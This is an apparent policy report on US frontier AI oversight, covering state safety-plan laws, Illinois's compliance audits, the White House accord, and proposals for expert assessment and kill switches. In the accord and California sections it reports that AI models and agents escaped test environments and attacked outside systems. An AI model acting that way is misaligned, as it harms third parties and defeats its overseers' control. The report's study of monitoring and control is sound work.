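The argument that states should gather evidence before requiring outside review goes back to 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits. He wrote in his veto message, which R Street quotes with approval, that AI regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". On this view, a state should not require every large developer to buy outside review before anyone knows what problems it catches, and states can instead try different approaches and copy whatever works. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes states as already doing so.

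Disclosure laws produce evidence about developers' plans but very little about whether outside review works. Researchers can study the results of reviews only after someone requires them or persuades companies to accept them. The Illinois audits starting in 2028 will supply some of that evidence, but only about compliance.

Waiting also carries a political risk. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that modest standards could "get locked in as the long-term norm". He supported the Illinois bill as a low baseline.

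Trade groups have also argued that states should keep their laws alike. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, complained that Illinois's audit requirement broke with the principle that three states would follow the same framework in the first year of such laws. He also called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers.

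The cost argument is weak, because Illinois requires audits only from large frontier developers. Kudon replied that $500 million in revenue will not be much money as the industry grows, and that small companies building on larger models may cross the computing threshold. But a startup that crossed that threshold would not need an audit until its revenue passed $500 million, and it could presumably afford legal help by then.

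The desire for uniform state rules best explains what happened in New York. Governor Hochul opened negotiations over the RAISE Act with a text almost identical to California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*. Her rewrite removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which was the closest any of the three states had come to a legal limit on remaining risk. A company can now write roughly one plan for all three states. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, cited the few additions legislators won back as proof that California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

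The companies that would have to pay for the audits did not join the trade groups in Illinois, and OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. OpenAI later called it one of the country's strongest frontier AI safety laws and described the three states as the beginnings of a de facto national framework, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The two companies' support was for a compliance audit, and we can't infer from it whether they would accept a law that let an outsider judge their residual risk.

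### The White House accord

The voluntary alternative took its clearest form on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has four layers of control:

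1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that staff fix any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
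4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The concern about hacking had a basis in real events, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had by then all disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the flexibility of this approach. A company can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and the signatories can change their methods as the technology changes. Cato also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke its promises, because it made them in public.

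The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge. According to the National Law Review, it also sets no qualifications or independence rules for the outside assessors and does not require anyone to publish their findings. Zachary Basu of Axios summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

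The accord's wording would also make a court case difficult. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. A former official at CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks, writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would strike both words from an agreement because they would make a breach impossible to prove. The closing lines are a little firmer, describing the companies as "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, in the text published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

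According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed on December 3 to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. These promises are more precise than the accord's, so a company that broke one would be easier to catch. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, before the auditor had any findings.

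Even a finished assessment might not reveal much. The accord lets an assessor attack the invented developer's safeguards, which would show that they fall short of the company's own 95% bar. But it also lets an assessor confirm only that the classifiers are on and staff are reading the alerts, and such an assessor could report that everything was working. The accord doesn't ask the assessor whether 95% is good enough, so it requires less than an expert assessment.

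Cato also notes that an agreement would not bind new developers that never signed it, and that smaller companies had no say in rules that may end up governing them.

State law could make some of these promises enforceable. A company that included the four layers in its safety plan would have to follow them in California, but no company is required to include them.

### How good the published plans are

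The case for relying on published plans is stronger if the plans are good. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve plans against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that work. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

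Almost all the companies had the same gaps. They generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks. METR had found conditions for stopping development in most of the plans it compared, so the low marks on pausing probably reflect vague conditions more than missing ones.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared eight developers' plans with the EU's Code of Practice in late 2025. It gave no scores in this comparison, but it reached similar conclusions about detail:

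| Developer | What the plan offered on safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | High-level outcomes, without measurable steps for reaching them |
| OpenAI | Illustrative examples only |
| Google DeepMind | No specific security measures, because the company expected them to change |
| Meta | Some examples, with no fixed set |
| xAI | General measures that did not correspond to its danger thresholds |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No published plan found |

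A defender of disclosure can fairly reply that both studies graded documents, and a careful company can write a vague plan. Some of the criteria may also be unfair. Older industries can put numbers on risk because they have decades of accident records, but a developer that published a precise tolerance for AI catastrophes today would be partly guessing. The plans also date from 2025, before the state laws took effect, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since written new ones. Most importantly, outsiders could grade these plans only because the companies had published them, which is how disclosure should work.

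The low scores still weaken the case, because publishing a plan informs people but protects them only if developers respond to criticism. A developer could publish a plan that scores 20%, read the criticism and change nothing. The state laws would not force a change, since each developer decides how strict its plan is.

### Developers that loosened their plans

Some companies have made their plans less strict. In April 2025 OpenAI revised the plan it then used, the Preparedness Framework, and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of dangerous capability. It also added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

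In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that the standard no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. In February 2026, it rewrote its commitments to depend partly on what its competitors do.

Both companies cite competition in their reasoning, and the concern is a serious one. If one careful developer stops while others continue, less careful companies may build equally dangerous models. A developer may also learn that an old rule was badly designed. Companies must be able to change their plans to improve them, and a law that punished every relaxation would lead companies to promise less in the first place.

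Outsiders know about all these changes because the companies published them. State law now requires a public justification for each material change, but the company writes it. Readers can see that Anthropic stopped guarding against one kind of insider under that standard. They can't see how many employees could have copied the weights, or how much harder the old standard would have made copying them, so they can't judge how much the risk rose.

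## The case for requiring compliance audits

Outsiders can read a developer's promises in its published safety plan, but they can't tell from the plan whether staff keep them. Supporters of mandatory compliance audits want an independent auditor to check this every year, while letting the developer decide what to promise. Illinois is the first state to require such an audit, and the debate over its law has mostly been about one clause.

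### The Illinois clause

Subsection 10(d) of the Illinois Act requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The requirement applies from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The subsection sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The duty to have a safety plan also starts on January 1, 2028, so an auditor who began work that day would have little to examine, and the first informative reports may not appear until 2029.

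The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on safety plans, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use assessments, redactions and false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations generally, but the Act's audit requirement is narrower. An auditor would review how a company handles incidents only to the extent that its safety plan covers them.

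The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from financial auditing. It must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has used such specialists only as contractors could therefore qualify.

The developer chooses the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any of the fee depend on the findings. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. Owning shares clearly counts, but a large consulting contract might not.

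The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The clause does not mention access to the model or interviews with staff, so an auditor may have to negotiate for both. For security, the developer can also make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking, forbid copying and require confidentiality.

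These rules respond to a real danger. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. But an auditor who can't keep notes will have trouble defending a finding that the developer disputes.

The auditor's report must contain:

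- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, a phrase the Act does not define
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real power
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
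- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, and how the auditor manages conflicts
- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact what it gives them. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from public records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to hold some. But no clause entitles officials to an unredacted report, and the attorney general would probably have to seek one through an investigation or a lawsuit.

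The developer may redact the audit report on the same grounds as a transparency report, such as protecting trade secrets. Because the developer makes these redactions after the auditor has finished, that auditor can't check them. The next year's auditor could, because the rules on redactions are part of Section 10 and the auditor is entitled to the unredacted versions. An improper redaction might therefore go unnoticed for a year.

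A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish the report faces the same civil penalties as one that breaks its plan, up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and an unfavourable report doesn't trigger a penalty by itself, but it could help the attorney general build a case. The law firm Cooley warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits.

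### Why supporters want it

Scott Wisor is policy director of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that helped shape the Illinois bill. He told WIRED that AI companies "grade their own homework" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). California and New York can punish a company for breaking its safety plan, but the law firm Akerman notes that neither state has a clear way to verify that companies follow their plans. A state would probably learn of an undisclosed breach only from an employee or after something had gone wrong.

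The largest developers have made much the same argument. Ann O'Leary of OpenAI wrote in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that the state will not have to rely on companies simply asserting that they comply. In a press release from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez praised the law for pairing transparency with independent verification.

The companies' support is some evidence that the audit is workable, but they also have their own reasons to support it. A developer that already follows its plan gives up little, and it learns whether its competitors follow theirs. Homewood and colleagues consider this knowledge especially valuable because some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors release. Anthropic also influenced the clause. Legislators addressed concerns from Anthropic and other groups when they amended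 the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protections for confidential information, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

An audit can change a company's behaviour before the auditor arrives. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before 2028 so that they can fix problems early. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that some tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. This research comes from other fields, so we can only guess how large either effect would be at an AI company. The Illinois Act does little to encourage employees to speak up to auditors, because its whistleblower rules do not include auditors among the people covered employees can report to.

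Another argument is that accountants already know how to do this kind of work. Homewood and colleagues describe a common method in which the reviewer turns the plan into a list of specific controls and checks each one. For the invented developer with its 1,000 misuse requests, the list would include when the committee saw the results and whether anyone had the authority to stop the release. Checking these items depends more on access and patience than on knowledge of biology.

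The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) carry out some of them. Wisor told WIRED that people broadly expect developers to use the same firms in Illinois. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, said legislators kept the audit because both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do it. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four high on compliance work and low on AI expertise, so they suggest, among other options, pairing a Big Four firm with a specialist such as METR.

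Auditing a company against its own plan also spares state officials from deciding which tests to use or how much risk is too much. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) gives OpenAI's version of this argument. Lehane wants every state law to include independent audits, but he says federal experts with access to classified systems should do the highly technical reviews. The drawback is that the state never examines the developer's standards, and the federal framework for testing models was still unfinished when Lehane wrote in July 2026.

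Trade groups doubted that the audit would accomplish anything. CCIA (2026), which represents communications and technology firms, asked the governor to veto the bill because audits without certified auditors or agreed standards risked becoming "process for process's sake". NetChoice (2026) called the audit requirement "theater". Both wanted Illinois to first study whether such audits were feasible. CCIA pointed to Virginia, which has told a state agency to find out whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license organisations to apply them.

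Part of NetChoice's testimony attacked a ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and rules on child safety, neither of which is in the final Act. The rest of its objection, like TechNet's, is weaker against this audit than against an expert assessment, because most of the standard comes from the developer's own plan. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) adds that the mandate gives auditors a reason to develop their methods and time to do so before it starts in 2028. It is uncertain whether enough competent auditors will exist by then.

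### What the auditor does not decide

Under the Act, a safety plan must describe how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The auditor checks whether the developer carried out that review as described. If the reviewers wrongly concluded that the safeguards were adequate, the developer has still complied.

Wisor, who campaigned for the audit, acknowledges in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that a company could promise to do "A, B, C, and D", do all four and have an evaluator confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". Cooley writes that AI audits require companies to verify the "actual effectiveness" of their safeguards. That may be true of a thorough audit, but subsection 10(d) doesn't require this verification.

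Two parts of the clause do give the auditor some room to consider substance. The auditor assesses internal controls and could report that the safety officer has no real power to delay a release. The audit also covers the ban on false statements, because that ban is part of Section 10. An internal memo showing that the developer in the earlier example knew its 98% figure was wrong would be grounds to report a violation. Without such a memo, the auditor could question the figure only by arguing that the company had no reasonable basis for it, and few accountants would feel qualified to do so.

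### Two invented developers

Alder and Birch are hypothetical large frontier developers with similar models. Alder's plan allows a release only if the safeguards stop at least 95% of attempts by outside experts who adapt their methods as they go, and it commits Alder to repeating that test every three months. During the year, Alder's staff finish one of the four tests six weeks late because they are busy with a new model. The safeguards stop 97% of attempts.

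Under Birch's plan, staff will test safeguards "as appropriate" before release and "may" consult outside experts. A few employees spend an afternoon trying to misuse the model, a manager approves the release, and nobody consults an outsider. The safeguards would stop only 80% of determined attackers, but nobody at Birch has measured this.

The earlier calculation assumed that 200 people a year try to misuse each model and that 1% of those who get through succeed. Under the same assumptions, six people a year get past Alder's safeguards, for an expected 0.06 successful attacks, and 40 get past Birch's, for an expected 0.4.

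| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial compliance | Yes | Yes |
| Material deviations | One safeguard test six weeks late | None |
| Recommendations | Protect the testing schedule from new projects | None |
| Internal controls | A senior officer can block a release; complete test records | One manager approves releases; a record shows that testing took place |
| Expected successful attacks a year (not in the audit report) | 0.06 | 0.4 |

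Someone who read only the published summaries would probably think Birch was the more careful company, although its model creates nearly seven times as much risk as Alder's. Alder is also the only one in legal danger, because it broke its plan. The attorney general could seek a penalty even though the auditor found substantial compliance.

A conscientious auditor might criticise Birch for letting one manager approve every release, or report that "as appropriate" is too vague to audit. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to flag commitments that need a more precise definition, but the Illinois Act does not require this. Birch's plan must still cover all ten subjects in the Act, so it can be vague about its danger thresholds but cannot leave them out.

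### Whether audits reward vague promises

After reading these two reports, Alder's lawyers might advise the company to replace "every three months" with "regularly". The Act would allow the change as long as Alder published a justification. Schwab makes this objection to New York's law in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. She argues that when a state punishes developers for breaking their own plans, it rewards plans that minimise the chance of a violation over plans that minimise catastrophic risk. She compares a compliance-only auditor to a detective who checks that a suspect's alibi is consistent and has "only verified a story".

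New York doesn't require audits, so the incentive she describes comes from the penalty. An audit strengthens that incentive by making a breach more likely to be discovered.

Developers were writing vague safety plans before any state required an audit. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" and Google DeepMind's that it expects its security measures "to evolve substantially". They warn that reviews of such commitments can become box-ticking. This wording predates the Illinois law, so it does not prove that audits make plans weaker. With plans this vague, auditors will often have little to test at first. How companies respond to audits will be unclear until they have revised their plans after the first few reports.

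Supporters can reply that the public will notice, because Birch must publish its plan. Researchers and journalists can compare it with Alder's, and the auditor's account of its methods would show how little there was to check. Akerman describes this approach as "buyer beware". It works better for ordinary products than for catastrophic risks, because most victims of a biological attack would not be Birch's customers. Customers who like the model may not care how the company tests it.

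The ban on false statements limits what a company with a vague safety plan can say about itself. Birch can't advertise rigorous outside testing that never happened, and its auditor should catch the claim if it does. But the ban does little to constrain a company that promises little and makes few claims about itself.

A final reply is that the requirements can be strengthened over time. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies replace optional wording with conditions. Instead of saying that it "may consult experts," a company would state which test results would oblige it to consult them. A state could require this without setting any thresholds itself. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the Illinois agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, and that other states set standards for the plans themselves.

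From January 2029, the agency must also report every year on critical safety incidents and any changes it recommends to the Act, which O'Leary calls a "feedback loop". The audits could provide useful evidence for those recommendations, especially if auditors say which promises they could not test. The agency will have at most one year of audit reports by the first deadline, all redacted by the developers.

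Anthropic (2026), which supports compliance audits, has proposed that governments also require an independent evaluator to publish a judgement on each developer's own assessment of its risks.

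## The case for requiring expert assessment

An expert assessor would judge Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, differently from the compliance auditor. She would ask Birch for evidence that its safeguards work, learn that nobody had measured their effectiveness, and test them herself by attacking them. After finding that they stop only 80% of determined attackers, she would report that Birch's plan does not control the risk, even though Birch followed it. Some policy researchers, and now the governor of California, want a law that requires this kind of assessment of the largest developers.

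### The argument

The reasoning behind a mandate has five steps:

1. People outside the company would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.
2. Developers face commercial pressure to release models, which can distort their judgement of the risk.
3. Much of the evidence about the risk is confidential, and it takes expertise to interpret.
4. A developer that faithfully follows a bad plan does not reduce the risk.
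5. So the law should require someone independent, with expertise and access to the evidence, to judge whether the plan works and how much risk remains.

Suppose each successful biological attack did $1 billion in damage, the figure in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. Birch's 0.4 expected attacks a year would cause $400 million in expected damage, and Alder's 0.06 would cause $60 million. Birch saves a little money by testing less, but most of the extra $340 million in damage would fall on people who never chose its model, because the victims could live anywhere.

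Lawsuits could return some of that cost to Birch. But a catastrophe could bankrupt a company before it had compensated everyone, and some insurers refuse to cover any harm from AI (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Developers also have reason to avoid a disaster because one accident can set back a whole industry, as Three Mile Island set back nuclear power. But a careless developer would share that loss with its careful competitors, so it still has too little reason to be careful.

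Sanders (2026) points out in *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* that developers must also turn very large investments into revenue, which creates a tension between profit and spending on safety. Managers may press safety staff to test less or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. Brundage and colleagues add that members of close-knit teams tend to keep quiet about their doubts and explain away warnings, so an outsider can help even when nobody is cutting corners.

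In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Schwab uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. The Federal Aviation Administration had gradually handed certification work to Boeing's own employees, and the company was under pressure to avoid new pilot training. The aircraft was certified with a flawed control system, and 346 people died in two crashes. Cases like this show that self-certification can fail badly, but not how often it fails, because people rarely write about the aircraft that were fine.

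Evidence about a model's safety often has to stay secret. Developers withhold details of how someone might use a model to build a weapon because publishing them would help attackers. They may also use some models only inside the company, or give certain customers versions with fewer safeguards. Researchers who test the public product never see these models.

Someone who saw all of a developer's evidence would still need expertise to interpret it. A layperson who read Birch's record of its afternoon of testing might learn only that the staff failed to get dangerous help from the model, while a biosecurity specialist might notice that the staff had asked the wrong questions.

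As for following a bad plan, Birch kept every promise it made and still creates far more risk than Alder.

### What opponents dispute

Few opponents deny that outsiders would bear the harm or that much of the evidence is confidential. They mostly dispute the assumption that an outside expert can judge a safety plan well enough for the review to be worth requiring. The trade groups that fought the Illinois audit made three complaints about the assessor's role, citing missing standards, uncertified auditors and subjective verdicts.

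Researchers who see benefits in outside assessment have similar worries. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and that there is little agreement about the key risks.

Supporters can reply that developers have to work with the same immature science. If nobody can tell whether safeguards stop 98% of attackers or 90%, then the developer's claim that remaining risk is low has no better support than an outsider's doubts. This reply only partly succeeds, because the developer knows more about its model than an outsider does. But opponents still can't cite weak tests as a reason to trust the developer's results.

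An assessor also doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth paying. If an assessment costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of getting Birch to bring its safeguards up to Alder's level, the expected saving is $34 million a year. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out delays, staff time, the risk of leaks and the false confidence that a favourable report can create.

Another objection is that the argument supports better standards rather than mandatory expert review. A state could require every developer to promise what Alder promises, which is to test every three months with outside attackers and meet a 95% bar. A compliance audit would then catch Birch without anyone having to make a subjective judgement.

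This would fix a lot and stop companies from protecting themselves with vague plans. But Birch could hire weak attackers, record a score of 97% and pass, so someone would still have to judge whether the test was hard enough. A state could write a more detailed rule about the attackers, but attackers' methods would change faster than the rule. Standards can reduce how much an assessor has to decide, but they can't remove the need for judgement.

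Schwab accepts that regulators would have to write minimum criteria for a good plan, but she wants legislators to require the assessment without waiting for them. Until the criteria were written, companies would face the unwritten standard that critics complain about. Legislators could reduce that problem by delaying penalties for a bad assessment until the criteria exist.

The case for requiring assessment by law, rather than leaving it voluntary, depends mostly on competition. A careless developer can skip outside assessment and make safety claims similar to those of a careful developer that pays for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones will be at a disadvantage and the public will still be exposed to those with the weakest safety practices. But their eight recommendations don't include a general legal duty. They rely on measures such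 as insurance and government purchasing to persuade companies to take part.

### Who would judge the plans

The argument shows at most that someone independent should judge the plan, not whether that should be a private firm or the government. The main proposals differ on this point.

Schwab would have New York rely on private assessors accredited by an independent body. The state's new AI office could write the accreditation criteria with help from federal agencies that have more technical expertise. Developers might choose their own assessors for about the first 18 months. Developers could not use confidentiality agreements to keep the findings from regulators.

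She also wants assessments at more points in a model's life. When a company plans a training run above a set amount of computing, an assessor would consider whether the model is likely to gain abilities the existing plan can't manage. Further assessments would follow at intervals after release and after any critical safety incident.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that advocates AI regulation, wants the federal government to do the assessment. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, proposes a national law covering developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The law would have no revenue threshold, so it would cover well-funded startups that the state laws mostly leave alone.

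Each developer would still publish a safety plan, but the plan would have to meet minimum federal standards and cover automated AI research and harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The regulator would update the standards on a fixed cycle and could never reduce the margin of safety. When one company demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require it of every developer in the next cycle. If Alder's regular attack tests proved practical, Birch might soon have to run them too.

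ARI separates *compliance assurance*, which is similar to a compliance audit, from *adequacy assurance*, which checks whether the plan meets the federal standards. Government examiners would do both at first, because ARI thinks no healthy market of private assessors exists yet. The examiners would test models, and a standing team would examine each developer's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

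Private assessors could later take over much of the compliance work in three phases:

1. The government does every examination.
2. The government and one accredited private assessor, chosen by the developer, each examine the developer in every area of risk.
3. Two private assessors do the work in each area, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government.

The government would keep doing some examinations in every phase so that its staff don't lose their skills. It would never hand over the judgement of adequacy, because ARI regards that as a public policy decision that shapes the next set of standards.

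Brundage and colleagues disagree with ARI about who should do most of the assessments. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new models, and that using private assessors avoids giving one institution too much power over AI. They think governments should set minimum requirements, accredit the assessors and punish negligent ones. ARI thinks the government can maintain the expertise but will probably run short of staff as the number of examinations grows.

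ARI would also give an adverse judgement much more force than a published opinion. It wants development or deployment to stop until any dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate is resolved. Critics of subjective verdicts would object strongly, because a mistaken examiner could delay a safe model.

Separately, senior officials could order an emergency halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits. States could still set stricter rules, and the law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

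### Four levels of assurance

An assessment can take two weeks or several years, so a law that required only "an expert assessment" would leave much undefined. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean a compliance audit combined with an expert assessment. Under their definition, assessors would verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

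Expert reviewers would also examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one model can give a misleading picture of its overall risk. A developer may keep a riskier model for internal use, or loosen a filter after the test. It may also protect its public product well while leaving its model weights easy to steal.

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an assessment deserves. The cost figures are rough guesses, and the dates are estimates from January 2026 that assume enough investment.

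| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| 2: moderate assurance | At least several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

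At level 1, a small team tests one AI system. It can query several versions of the model, switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and see a limited amount of internal information. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It mostly relies on the company's claims for everything else, and it could miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out. An assessment at this level would probably reveal that Birch's safeguards are weak, because Birch has done little to test them.

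At Level 2, assessors also see internal records, such as unredacted safety cases and samples of test logs, and interview staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses, so they can detect negligence and cherry-picked results. They would have a good chance of discovering that the first invented developer's 98% figure came from requests in plain wording. But they still assume that the parts they didn't sample resemble the parts they did, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

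Level 3 removes most of the need for that trust. Assessors stay for years and can examine any system or decision, including the inner workings of every model. They review major decisions as the company makes them and track its use of computing power to look for large undisclosed training runs. Someone other than the company must pay them. A company that tampered with the monitoring equipment might still fool them.

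Level 4 is designed for cases where the company may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams inspect its facilities at short notice, check the hardware for tampering, use records that nobody can secretly alter, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The idea comes from arms control, and the paper suggests that the United States and China might need something like it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

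Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Even a $1 million assessment would cost a large frontier developer at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue, so cost is not a strong objection to either level. An Illinois auditor, who has a right to documents but no clear right to test the model, might not reach even level 1.

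Dean Ball, who complained that federal officials were holding back models without a clear standard, co-wrote the paper. The paper notes that not every author endorses every claim in it, but his involvement suggests that someone can oppose improvised licensing and still take outside assessment seriously.

### California's change of course

California has moved closer to requiring expert assessment than any other state. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice on frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It emphasised transparency, reporting of harmful events and thresholds that can change with the technology, according to the National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025).

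They also concluded that the industry needs independent outside evaluations, according to CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation. Safety advocates had split over the draft that March, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025). Some welcomed its support for third-party audits, while others wanted tougher rules.

SB 53 followed later that year but did not require outside audits. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence while trusting companies to design their own safety practices. But it does not let any California agency demand access to a model, and the state has so far done little to verify those practices.

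In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about assessors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies with the technical expertise to assess AI systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

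By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. On September 18, Newsom ordered his agencies to consider stronger rules, including some from the bill he had vetoed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to report on whether four changes to the law were feasible and likely to work:

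- requiring large frontier developers to host IVOs on site for periodic audits and evaluations
- requiring independent verification of safety plans, transparency reports and risk assessments, using standards that an IVO considers adequate
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and regular checks by an IVO that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model

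The order also told the agency to publish its criteria for certifying IVOs by May 1, 2027. It could not impose any of the four changes because they need legislation.

Five days later Newsom named four advisers: Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford University, and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer (Newsroom America, *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*, 2026). The agency consulted them and the Office of Emergency Services for its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

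Newsom presented the 85-page report in Washington on November 18 and offered it as a template for federal law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Its main recommendations are:

- The state sets baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, so companies no longer decide for themselves what is good enough.
- Licensed IVOs turn those standards into tests, and assess developers throughout training, development and deployment.
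- IVOs get the access they need and give the state their findings without redactions.
- The state can revoke the licence of an IVO that lacks independence or skill, and considers assigning IVOs to developers itself.
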